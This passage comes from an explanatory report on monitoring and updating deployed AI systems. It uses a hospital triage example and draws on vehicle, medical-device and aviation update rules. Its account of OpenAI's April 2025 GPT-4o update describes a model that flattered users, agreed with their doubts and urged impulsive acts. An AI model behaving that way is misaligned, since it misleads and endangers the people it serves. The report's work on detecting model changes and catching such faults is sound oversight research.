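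| Method | AUROC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing passages of text, as in the 2024 audit | 0.67 | $146 |
| Asking 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Tracking token probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |

They then monitored 189 models on live services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect stability because the weights are public. The researchers contacted providers about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed a change. Two declined to give details, and two did not reply.

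The 37 changes average 0.86 per model per year, or about one every 14 months. This is some of the first evidence on r, the rate of changes that invalidate safety evidence, which determines how often an operator should renew it. The estimate is rough because some of the changes may have been harmless and the researchers counted only large shifts. The rate varied widely between services, from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI. For OpenAI, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.43 a year, based on 6.9 years of combined observation.

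Only 23% of the working services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many model providers, returned token probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues therefore developed a test that needs only the model's answers. It uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, a model should always choose the most likely token, but when two are tied, tiny rounding differences decide between them and the answer varies from one request to the next. Even a slight change to the weights breaks the tie, so the model gives the same answer every time.

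The researchers find such prompts by sending many very short ones three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. They take 50 reference answers to each of five tied prompts, and later collect three new answers to each. One prompt alone would be unreliable because, if its two answers are equally likely, three new answers will all be the same by chance a quarter of the time (2 × (1/2)³). The chance of this happening with all five prompts is about one in 1,000.

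This test reached an AUROC of 0.9, and running it hourly cost $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only answers cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. The researchers also monitored 53 models on live services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, including Together AI's switch to Ministral.

The hospital may not be able to use either method. Anthropic has removed the temperature setting from its newest interface, so operators using that interface cannot set it to zero. Some services also hide a model's reasoning, including the first token. The hospital could still count how often the assistant marks borderline messages as urgent, but it would need many more requests to reach the same sensitivity.

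These tests are also poor at finding faults that affect only a few requests. Suppose the hospital sends 15 test requests a day, three for each of five prompts. At the 0.8% rate of Anthropic's first fault, the chance that at least one of them reaches a wrong server is about 11%. At 16%, two or three would reach one on a typical day, which might barely move the average. Checking every live answer automatically works better for rare faults. The hospital can reject any answer other than "urgent" or "routine" and send the original message to a nurse. This would catch stray Thai characters, but not an urgent message wrongly labelled "routine".

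A positive result shows that something has changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. The hospital can narrow down the cause by sending one set of prompts straight to the model and another through the complete assistant. If only the second set's answers have changed, the cause is probably in the hospital's own prompt, filter or data. If both have changed, the cause is probably on the vendor's side. Either way, the hospital has to repeat its safety test to find out whether the assistant still meets the 1% limit.

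### Assistants that learn or remember

All these tests compare the running system with a fixed version. But some systems change through use, so the version that passed the test may exist for only a day.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers models whose weights would update as they work. Today's evaluations assume that a developer trains a model, freezes it, tests it and then releases it. A model that kept learning would move away from the tested version without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose a programming assistant refuses some requests, and users object that they are security professionals. Most are telling the truth, so the model learns that objections are usually legitimate and refuses less often. The earlier test of its refusals is then out of date, even though no one has attacked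 the model. Continuous testing would not fully solve this, because the model could also learn from the tests.

The essay offers no measurements and acknowledges that leading models do not yet learn this way at scale. It also separates such learning from memory, in which a system saves notes or looks up documents without changing its weights. The distinction matters for repair because an operator can delete a harmful note, but nobody can reliably remove one lesson from a model's weights. It matters less for the safety case because, if the assistant's notes influence how it sorts messages, they are part of the system, and the hospital's test covered only the notes that existed that day.

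Few published measurements show how agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps) change over time, but the Codex investigation contains one. When a conversation grows too long, Codex summarises it and continues from the summary. OpenAI's evaluations confirmed that performance falls as the number of summaries in a session rises, though the company didn't say by how much. It changed the software to avoid summarising summaries, and now advises users to keep conversations short. Claude Code's idle-session bug accidentally tested the same question, since the model kept working while losing the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Both cases concern single sessions, so they don't show what happens to an agent that accumulates notes for a year.

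Suppose the hospital's assistant saves a note whenever a nurse corrects it. One anxious patient writes every day, and nurses keep moving his messages from "urgent" to "routine". After three months, the assistant may have learned to discount his messages, and perhaps those of anyone who writes like him. To detect this, the hospital could copy the assistant each week and run the fixed prompts on the copy twice, once with the notes it had at approval and once with the current ones. The model and prompt are the same in both runs, so a consistent difference must come from the notes. Using a copy keeps the test messages out of the live assistant's memory.

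The hospital can then set a limit on how much the answers may change, similar to the "drift bounds" that the Oxford essay proposes for learning models. If the answers exceed the limit, the hospital restores the approved notes and tests again. To do the same for a model whose weights change, the hospital would need saved copies of the weights, which a vendor is unlikely to provide.

### What to record for each release

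The hospital can't collect a reference sample after the model has changed, so it has to make its records when it approves each release. These records serve the same purpose as the software identification numbers in vehicles, but they have to cover parts the hospital doesn't control.

| What to record | What it can show later |
|---|---|
| Snapshot name, interface version, and whether requests go to the vendor directly or through a cloud company | Whether the hospital asked for the same model by the same route |
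| Full text of the prompt, filter rules, tool descriptions and settings | Whether anyone at the hospital changed them |
| A copy of the assistant's notes and the format of the medicines list | Whether memory or data explains a difference |
| The fixed prompts and every reference answer, with times and any token probabilities | Whether the model's behaviour has changed since approval |
| Real messages and the assistant's answers, as far as privacy law allows | When a change began and which patients it affected |

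For an open-weight model, the hospital should also record the versions of the serving software and the type and number of chips. It should save a hash of the weight file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents that will almost certainly change if anything in the file changes. With a hosted model, the hospital can't get this hash and has to rely on the model's answers.

A snapshot fixes the model's weights, but the vendor can still change the filters, hidden instructions and serving software around them. Ordinary operation can also affect the answers, because computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025) explains that these differences can build up over a long chain of reasoning until the model reaches a different answer. The number and type of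 chips and the number of requests processed together can all have this effect, even when the software always picks the most likely word. *Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary of the same research, reports that these details alone changed one small reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9%.

An assistant that answers in one word would probably vary less. Even so, the hospital should collect its reference answers at different hours and on different days, so they include the service's normal variation. It should also be wary of approving an assistant that barely meets the 1% limit, since the same snapshot might fail on a busier day or on different chips.

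## Approving and delivering updates

The hospital's records of each release help it notice unannounced changes. The hospital also has to make changes of its own, such as adding a warning sign to the prompt or moving to a newer model. Each time, someone must decide whether the old approval still covers the system, install the change without disrupting patient care, and be ready to undo it. Car makers face the same decisions under UN Regulation 156, which covers vehicles whose software can change after they leave the factory.

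### How an update reaches a car

In Europe and many other places, a car maker may sell a new design only after an authority has granted it type approval, which confirms that the design meets the safety rules. An over-the-air update, which is software sent through a network connection, can then change thousands of approved cars overnight. UN Regulation 156 (2021) sets conditions for such updates, and the European Union has made it part of whole-vehicle approval. Since 7 July 2026, the regulation has applied to every new complete vehicle whose maker uses updates to change approved characteristics after registration, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page by the Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority.

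Before considering any vehicle, the authority audits the maker's software update management system, which is the procedures and records the maker uses to prepare, check and deliver updates. The British authority also interviews the people involved. A certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it earlier if the maker no longer meets the requirements. If the certificate expires, car types the authority has already approved stay approved. According to *Software updates*, a page by the Dutch authority RDW, the maker remains responsible for the software throughout the vehicle's life.

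Suppose a carmaker wants to change its lane-keeping software so that the car steers more smoothly on bends. Its engineers begin with an impact assessment, in which they work out which other systems depend on the software, whether the update adds or alters any function, and whether the old test results still cover the car. They also have to record the purpose of the update, the systems it may affect, and whether the carmaker asked an authority to approve it.

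If the engineers conclude that the steering still has all its approved characteristics, the maker can release the update without a new approval. Otherwise, the maker must go back to the authority, which may accept that the car still complies or ask for a new test report. The authority then confirms the approval, extends it to cover the new software, or refuses. This arrangement relies heavily on the maker's judgement, because an authority may never look at an update that the maker considers harmless. The audits and compulsory records are meant to make it possible to check that judgement later.

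An RX software identification number (RXSWIN) connects the software to the approval. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation. Steering comes under Regulation 79, so its identifier is the RX79SWIN. It represents all the software that affects compliance with the steering rules, even if that software is spread across several of the car's computers. For each number, the maker keeps a register of the software versions it covers, with hashes or similar codes for detecting alterations.

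The number must change when an update leads to an extended or new approval. A small repair that does not change the approved characteristics gets a new entry in the register but can keep the old number. An inspector can plug a reader into the car's diagnostic port and find out which approval its software belongs to, without understanding every version of every program.

The maker then identifies the cars that should receive the update and checks that it is compatible with each car's last known hardware and software. The maker must also protect the update from tampering. Before installation, the owner must be able to find out what the update is for, which functions it changes, how long it will take and what will not work in the meantime. The car needs enough power to finish the installation and to recover if it fails. If installing the update while driving might be unsafe, the maker must ensure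 that nobody can drive the car until installation has finished. Some updates need skilled work, such as recalibrating a sensor, and can proceed only if a qualified person is present or in control.

After an update, the owner must be able to find out whether the installation succeeded. If it failed or stopped halfway, the car must restore the previous version or enter a safe state, a way of operating that carries no unreasonable risk.

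This protection covers only failed installations. If the new steering software installs correctly but steers badly, the regulation doesn't require that the car can return to the old version. For AI, this is the more important case, because a new model or prompt can run without technical errors and still give worse answers.

### The 2026 changes

The 2021 regulation let makers choose whether to use RXSWINs. In November 2025, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body responsible for these rules, adopted amendments by 42 votes to none, according to the *UN R156* page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Under the amended text, a maker needs an RXSWIN for every approval it assesses during an update, unless it plans no updates for that system, according to a working paper on the same site.

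Such amendments enter into force unless enough countries object within six months, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025). A change to the seat-belt rules from the same session entered into force on 4 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Regulators are still working out how the numbers should apply to older cars. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) summarises a plan to write them into 13 regulations, including those on braking and steering. Makers could also get separate approvals for the software in new cars and the software in cars already on the road. When the rules or the hardware change, a maker could then repair a six-year-old car without treating it as the same product as this year's model. The proposal would also make clear that a maker can keep extending an approval for registered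 cars after it stops building new ones.

A UN working party reviewed the plan in September 2026 but had not yet adopted it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, OICA, the international association of car makers, had questioned in February whether adding the numbers to every regulation would achieve much. The expert group on software updates may also propose dividing updates into categories. Its draft terms of reference, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would keep it working until November 2029. The car industry has found it hard to fit continual updates into a system designed for finished products, even though it already has type approvals, inspectors and diagnostic ports.

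### China and the United States

China gives its authorities more control over individual updates. In February 2025, two government bodies issued a joint notice on approvals, recalls and over-the-air updates for connected cars with driver assistance, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*. Digital Policy Alert's *China* reports that makers must test and report on safety features and submit details of their updates. Updates related to autonomous driving need the authorities' approval. This is meant to stop makers from using an update to hide a defect or escape liability for it, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

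A stricter draft followed in August 2025. It would forbid makers from releasing over-the-air updates without filing them first (Ge, 2025, *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control*). The consultation closed that September.

In the United States, at the other extreme, car makers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no authority approves a design or an update before it reaches owners. The federal regulator acts mainly afterwards, through investigations and recalls. This lets makers send out both repairs and mistakes quickly. China's approach makes it harder to conceal a defect, but urgent repairs may have to queue. The UN regulation lies between the two because the authority checks the maker's procedures in advance and looks at an individual update only if it affects an approval.

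### Where the vehicle rules fit a hosted model badly

A car maker installs software one car at a time, so each installation can wait until that car is parked and has enough power. A hosted model serves many customers at once, and if the hospital uses an alias, the vendor can switch the alias to a new model during the hospital's busiest hour. A snapshot is the closest equivalent to waiting until the car is parked, because it lets the hospital choose when to switch, at least until the model retires. The hospital still can't choose when the vendor changes the serving software.

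The impact assessment is also harder, because whoever does it must understand both the update and the approval. A car maker understands both, but the AI vendor hasn't seen the hospital's safety claims, and the hospital may not know what the vendor changed.

Engineers can trace which of a car's systems depend on a piece of steering code, but further training changes weights throughout a model, so nobody can rule out an effect on any particular kind of answer. When the model changes, the hospital should assume its old test results no longer apply. An impact assessment can still save work when the hospital edits one of its filter's rules or moves the medicines list to a new server.

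The RXSWIN is worth copying, with one number for each safety claim. The hospital could assign U-1 to everything that affects the claim about urgent messages, and C-1 to everything that affects the claim that all mentions of chest pain reach a nurse. If a filter on the original messages enforces the chest pain claim, a new model would change U-1 to U-2 and leave C-1 unchanged. An auditor could then see which tests the hospital had to repeat. For a hosted model, the register for each number would contain only the snapshot's name and the reference answers.

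Auditing the update process could carry over well to AI systems. A three-year certificate would span two or three models that each last 14 months, and one auditor could examine a vendor's release procedure for thousands of customers. But customers would have to decide whether to trust an auditor that someone else chose. Authorities already disagree about this for cars. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Germany reported problems with assessment and enforcement in a case where one authority certified the management system and another approved the vehicle. Germany wants the same authority to do both, but car makers oppose this.

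### Approving changes in advance

If every update needs a new approval, a manufacturer may leave a known weakness alone to avoid the paperwork. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers makers of medical devices that use AI another option, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes its future changes when it first applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can later make those changes without a new application. The FDA issued its final guidance in December 2024 and a further version in August 2025, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025). The Federal Register (2024) notice lists the three parts of a plan:

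1. A description of the planned changes.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and installing them. For each change, it covers the data, the retraining, the tests of performance and the update procedure, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025).
3. An assessment of the changes' impact, including the benefits and risks and how the protocol deals with the risks.

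The FDA expects each change in a plan to be specific enough to test, and the device has to keep its intended use. A maker of software that detects brain haemorrhages could plan to retrain it on scans from a new type of scanner, but could not use the plan to turn it into a stroke detector. If the retrained version fails the tests in the protocol, the maker can't release it under the plan. Changes outside the plan come under the ordinary rules, which may require a new application.

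The hospital could write a plan in this form for its message sorter, whether or not a regulator ever asks for one:

| Planned change | Protocol | Impact to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Add a warning sign to the prompt | Test on messages with and without the new sign; release if the assistant still meets the 1% limit | The assistant may pay less attention to the other signs, or mark too many messages as urgent |
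| Add a phrase to the chest-pain filter | Check that every test message containing a listed phrase reaches a nurse | Nurses may receive more false alarms |
| Move to the vendor's next model | Repeat the whole safety test on newly labelled messages, with separate results for children | Any kind of message may get a different answer |

The last row shows the limits of planning for AI. The hospital can be almost certain it will change models about eight times in ten years, but it can't describe a model that nobody has built yet, only specify the test that the model must pass. A regulator might reasonably find that too vague, because a fixed test may not reveal a new kind of mistake. The FDA's approach works better for a maker that retrains its own model than for one that depends on somebody else's.

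The European Union's AI Act also allows for planned changes. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications.

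The main difference is who checks the plan. The FDA reviews it before the device goes on sale. Under the AI Act, providers assess their own systems for most listed high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage. A provider could therefore write a permissive plan and approve it itself. An outside body would be involved if the system were part of a medical device that already needed one.

The test also matters to an operator that buys a finished product, because an organisation that substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. A hospital that rewrites the product's prompt might become its provider without realising it, so it should ask the maker which changes the original assessment allows.

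Planning changes in advance helps less for systems that are exempt because of their age. Their exemption ends with a "significant" design change, which the Act's preamble treats as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But an exempt system may never have had a conformity assessment under the Act, in which case its provider had no chance to record planned changes in one.

### OpenAI's flattering update

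In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained its decisions in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025). The account is OpenAI's own, but it includes admissions outsiders could hardly have discovered.

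The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that training teaches a model to increase. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the update went through four kinds of checks:

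| Check | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results, but no test for release measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users | Did not stop the release |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| A trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like it |

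The testers did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether unease that nobody could measure was enough reason to hold back an update with good scores. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling its testers on the basis of the automated tests and the user trial.

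The user trial could not have caught this fault. It measured whether people liked the answers, and flattery makes people like answers more, so a worse fault could have produced a better result. The hospital could make the same mistake if it judged a new version by how few complaints nurses made. A version that wrongly marked more messages as routine would give nurses less work, and they might well prefer it.

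OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday, it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems. Changing the instructions was useful because the change reached users before the previous version was fully restored.

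OpenAI then changed its release process. It said that behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trial looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy and planned an extra trial phase for volunteers who want to give direct feedback. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to list their known limitations.

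An audit under the vehicle rules might have found little wrong with OpenAI's earlier process, which included tests, reviewers, a trial and a way to roll back updates. To find its weaknesses, an auditor would have had to ask whether the tests measured the right things and whether anyone could stop a release over a concern that no test covered.

### Releasing an update in stages

The safest way to try a new version on live messages is to run it alongside the old one without acting on its answers. Both versions sort every message, nurses follow the old one, and doctors later read the messages on which the two disagree. If the versions disagree on 3% of the hospital's 3,000 weekly messages, doctors have 90 to read each week. Patients face no extra risk, and the hospital sees how the new version handles this month's messages instead of last year's. However, the hospital pays for two models during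 the trial, misses any mistakes the two share, and doesn't learn how nurses will react to the new version's answers, because nurses don't see them.

The next step is a staged release, in which the new version handles a small share of live messages. Suppose the hospital starts with 10%, or 300 messages a week, of which about 15 are urgent. It should choose patients at random, because results from one quiet clinic would be a poor guide to the others, and keep each patient on the same version throughout. Nurses reread everything the new version marks as routine, so they can quickly correct any mistakes they notice.

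The hospital also has to decide beforehand what result would make it go back. One possible rule is to restore the old version if the new one misses three of the first 60 urgent messages, which takes about four weeks to test. The chance that this rule stops the release depends on how bad the new version is:

| True miss rate of the new version | Chance of three or more misses in 60 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
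| 2% | 12% |
| 5% | 58% |
| 10% | 95% |

A small first stage is therefore good at stopping a disaster, but it would usually pass a version with a moderate decline, such as one that misses twice as many urgent messages as it should. The hospital still needs the full test before the release and monitoring after it. If the first stage goes well, the hospital can give the new version half of the messages, and then all of them.

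A miss count should not be the only condition for restoring the old version. The hospital might also do so if a single message about chest pain ends up among the routine ones, if the service keeps timing out, or if an experienced nurse reports that the answers seem wrong and nobody can explain why. The last condition will cause some unnecessary reversals, but after OpenAI's experience, that seems worth accepting, especially in the first weeks, when returning to the old version is still easy.

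To undo an update, the hospital has to restore the model, prompt, filter and any saved notes together, because a prompt written for the new model may work badly with the old one. It should rehearse and time this before the release. While the change is under way, nurses can read every message, which is the hospital's equivalent of a car's safe state.

The vendor also has to keep the old model available for a rollback. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, so a hospital that moved to its successor on 29 November could go back for only one day. To keep the old model in reserve throughout a four-week first stage, the hospital would have had to begin by the start of November. An open-weight model would avoid this deadline.

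The old version may still have the fault the update was meant to fix. Restoring it makes sense if the new fault is worse, as it was when airlines returned to earlier flight-control software on many Airbus A320s in November 2025. But if attackers are already exploiting a weakness in the old version, the hospital may be safer with neither version, and should let nurses sort the messages until it has a safe version.

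### When waiting is the greater danger

Testing takes time, and patients remain exposed to the old fault until it ends. The hospital can compare the two risks with a rough calculation:

**harm from waiting = extra misses per week from the old fault × weeks of delay**

**harm from releasing now = chance that the update is bad × extra misses per week if it is × weeks until the hospital goes back**

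In the children's clinic example, 150 urgent messages arrive each week. The current version misses about 1.55% of them, and an update should reduce that to about 0.7%. Each week of delay would therefore result in about 1.3 additional missed messages, or about 17 over a three-month test.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the update is bad and misses 10% of urgent messages, nearly 13 more a week than the current version misses. If the hospital took four weeks to notice and return to the current version, a bad update would cause about 51 additional misses. With a 5% chance of that happening, the expected harm is about 2.5 additional misses. On these invented figures, waiting three months would be safer only if the chance of a bad update were more than about one in three, even if the long test caught every bad update.

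The result depends heavily on the four weeks the hospital takes to notice a bad update. If it took a year, the expected harm from a bad update would rise to about 33, and the long test would be the safer choice. An operator that monitors its system well can therefore justify updating faster than one that doesn't. The calculation also counts all misses equally, so it can't be used to assess a rare fault that could kill many people at once.

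Before shortening a test, the hospital should look for a temporary measure that makes waiting safer, such as sending all children's messages directly to nurses until the full test is complete.

Some repairs can't wait, such as a fix for a weakness that lets outsiders read patients' messages. The hospital should write a shorter procedure for these cases in advance, stating which tests it will always run, which it may postpone until after the release, and who can approve an update at night. It should also set a date for completing the postponed tests, because staff will feel little pressure to do them once the emergency is over.

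## Correcting an unsafe fault in every copy in service

A hospital can usually choose when to update its own system, and can wait if tests run late. It has less choice when someone elsewhere discovers a dangerous fault in a design it shares with hundreds of other operators. Someone then has to reach all of them quickly, including those that have noticed nothing wrong. Aviation regulators do this with airworthiness directives, which are legally binding orders to correct an unsafe condition in all aircraft of a type. In November 2025, one of these orders required airlines to remove a software update from Airbus A320s before the aircraft carried passengers again. No authority can yet give a similar order to everyone who uses a particular AI model.

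### How an airworthiness directive works

Directives depend on reports, and US rules require airlines to tell the FAA about certain failures within 96 hours. The list in the FAA's *Service difficulty reports* includes false fire warnings as well as real fires, so airlines must report some events that endangered nobody. Manufacturers must report within 24 hours of determining that a reportable defect has occurred, according to the rule as reproduced by ARSA (2023), an association of aircraft repair businesses. The rule exempts foreign manufacturers such as Airbus, which report to their own authorities.

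Under eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, the FAA then issues a directive if an unsafe condition exists in a product and is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. A bolt left loose by a mechanic probably makes only that aircraft unsafe, but if the bolt works loose because of a design flaw, every aircraft of the type needs attention.

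A directive identifies the aircraft it covers, and it still applies if the owner has modified the affected part. It requires an action, such as an inspection, a repair or a limit on how airlines use the aircraft, and it sets a deadline. The operator is responsible for complying, so an airline that misses the deadline breaks the law every time it flies the aircraft, even if the delay is the manufacturer's fault.

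Anyone may propose a different method or a later deadline, for example because an earlier repair left no room for the new part. The proposal must provide an acceptable level of safety, and the operator may use it only after an FAA manager approves it. The FAA can also allow a flight to a repair base, unless it decides the aircraft can't make the trip safely. If a directive conflicts with the manufacturer's instructions, the operator must follow the directive.

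### The Airbus A320 in November 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped. The autopilot corrected the descent after four or five seconds, according to a notice from the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. The aircraft lost about 100 feet. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026).

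According to JetBlue's report to the FAA, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, the airline traced the problem to one of the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. Its mechanics replaced the computer, tested the system, found no further faults and declared it fit for service. That was a reasonable repair for one aircraft, but JetBlue could not tell from a single faulty computer that the design might be at fault.

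Airbus examined the design and reported in its *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025) that the computer was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104, and that earlier versions were not affected. Airbus (2025) explained publicly that intense solar radiation might corrupt data the flight controls need.

Radiation can do this because a single high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory or processor. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026), the safety engineer Dewi Daniels explains that the usual protection is to have several channels do the same calculation and use a vote to overrule any channel that disagrees. Software can add protection by keeping three copies of critical data, as his team did for the Airbus A380's landing gear. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that had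 too little protection of its own. He acknowledges that this is a guess, because the investigation was still open when he wrote in May 2026.

The authorities did not wait for a final explanation. On 28 November, 29 days after the flight, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025), which called the computer only a "possible contributing factor". The directive fits on three pages:

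| Part of the directive | What it specified |
|---|---|
| Unsafe condition | The elevators could move without a command and, at worst, overload the aircraft's structure |
| Applicability | All A319s, A320s and A321s, but only aircraft with L104 in certain configurations needed work |
| Action | Return each affected computer to L103+, an earlier version |
| Deadline | Before the next flight after 23:59 UTC on 29 November |
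| Exception | Up to three flights to a repair base, without passengers and not on routes far from a diversion airport |
| Preventing a relapse | Nobody may reinstall L104 on a corrected aircraft or turn an unaffected aircraft into an affected one |

The FAA issued its own directive the same day. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the order covered 2,007 aircraft on the US register, of which about 550 needed work. The FAA estimated three hours of labour per aircraft, or $255, but had no figure for parts. On many aircraft, mechanics could load the old software and read the part number to confirm that it had installed. Others needed replacement computers. Airbus asked airlines to report within a week of finishing.

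By 1 December, fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the work, according to Airbus. JetBlue still had 50 of its 150 affected aircraft on the ground on Sunday afternoon, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*. The Colombian airline Avianca stopped selling tickets for travel until 8 December, fearing long disruption. Even though the industry tracks every computer by part number, it took time to work out which aircraft had the fault. American Airlines first thought that 340 of its aircraft were affected, then reduced the number to 209 after Airbus clarified the criteria, ch-aviation (2025) reports.

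The airlines could correct the fault and return the aircraft to service before the companies settled who was to blame. Thales, which makes the computer, told Reuters that the function in question depended on software outside its responsibility (Hepher, 2025, *Airbus A320 repairs must be before next flight, bulletin shows*). The directive named Airbus as the holder of the design approval and set out what the airlines had to do.

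By reverting, the airlines gave up whatever the L104 update had been meant to improve. Airbus's list of modifications links L104 to a programme called "Safety Beyond Standard". They could revert because the earlier version still existed, did not have this fault, and would run on the same aircraft.

Once the aircraft were safe, EASA held a two-week public consultation in April 2026, and in July it replaced its short, strict emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026). The new directive keeps the ban on L104 but identifies the affected computers by part number, allows other suitable computers as well as those running L103+, and requires airlines to amend their flight manuals.

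### Driverless cars

Recalls of driverless cars offer a closer comparison with AI, because the fault is usually in how the system perceives or decides. In the United States, a car maker normally decides for itself that its product has a safety defect and reports a recall to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 over collisions with chains and gates, and 3,067 that December over vehicles that passed stopped school buses. It continued in 2026:

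| Reported to NHTSA | Fault | Vehicles or driving systems | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and in what weather the vehicles drive |
| July 2026 | Driving at speed into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Restrictions on freeway driving |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes; failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | A software update to reduce exposure to closed lanes |

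The numbers rise because Waymo's fleet is growing and each recall covers nearly every vehicle that can drive without a human. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the November figure includes all of the company's driverless vehicles.

Waymo can act much faster than Airbus. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle drove into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. The same day, the company changed its maps and weather controls to keep all 3,791 vehicles away from similar roads when flooding was likely, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo owns every vehicle, so it did not have to notify or persuade other owners, as Airbus does with airlines. It was still developing a permanent repair when it filed the report in May.

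Reaching every vehicle did not guarantee that the repair worked. After several vehicles drove into freeway construction zones in April and May, Waymo restricted freeway driving and wrote software to recognise such zones better. Every driverless vehicle had the software by 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). But between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo vehicles entered closed freeway lanes at least eight times. Waymo released another update on 6 November, and a few days later three more vehicles drove into lanes closed off with cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned the company from the state's freeways, according to *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026).

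The A320 repair was simpler because L104 had introduced the fault, so removing L104 fixed it. The construction-zone recall covers driving systems produced since March 2022, which suggests that Waymo had no earlier version that handled these zones reliably. Many faults in AI models are of this kind. The model never had the ability, and nobody noticed until a case required it. Going back to an older version doesn't fix such a fault, so the quickest protection is to stop using the system where the fault matters.

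Tesla can remotely update cars it has already sold. In December 2023, it recalled about two million cars in the United States for a software update that made Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, do more to keep drivers attentive. The following April, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update was adequate, partly because cars that had received it were still crashing. Regulators therefore need to count how many vehicles have received a repair and also check that it has reduced the danger.

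The UN regulation on automated driving, which the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted on 24 June 2026, should provide more of the data for such checks. It requires manufacturers to make a safety case, and to monitor and report on their systems throughout the vehicles' lives, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The vehicles must also record safety-relevant data. Authorities will audit the manufacturer's safety management, and the system must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

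GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a parallel text that sets out similar monitoring for use in national rules. That text matters for countries such as the United States, where car makers certify their own vehicles. China has said its own regulation will add more detailed requirements. If a fault appears in one country, reports from others could show whether it is local or part of the design.

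### Who must report an AI fault

AI has no single equivalent of the airline's report to the FAA. The main duties in European and American law differ in who reports, what counts and how quickly:

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, to the national market surveillance authority | 15 days after learning of a serious incident; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
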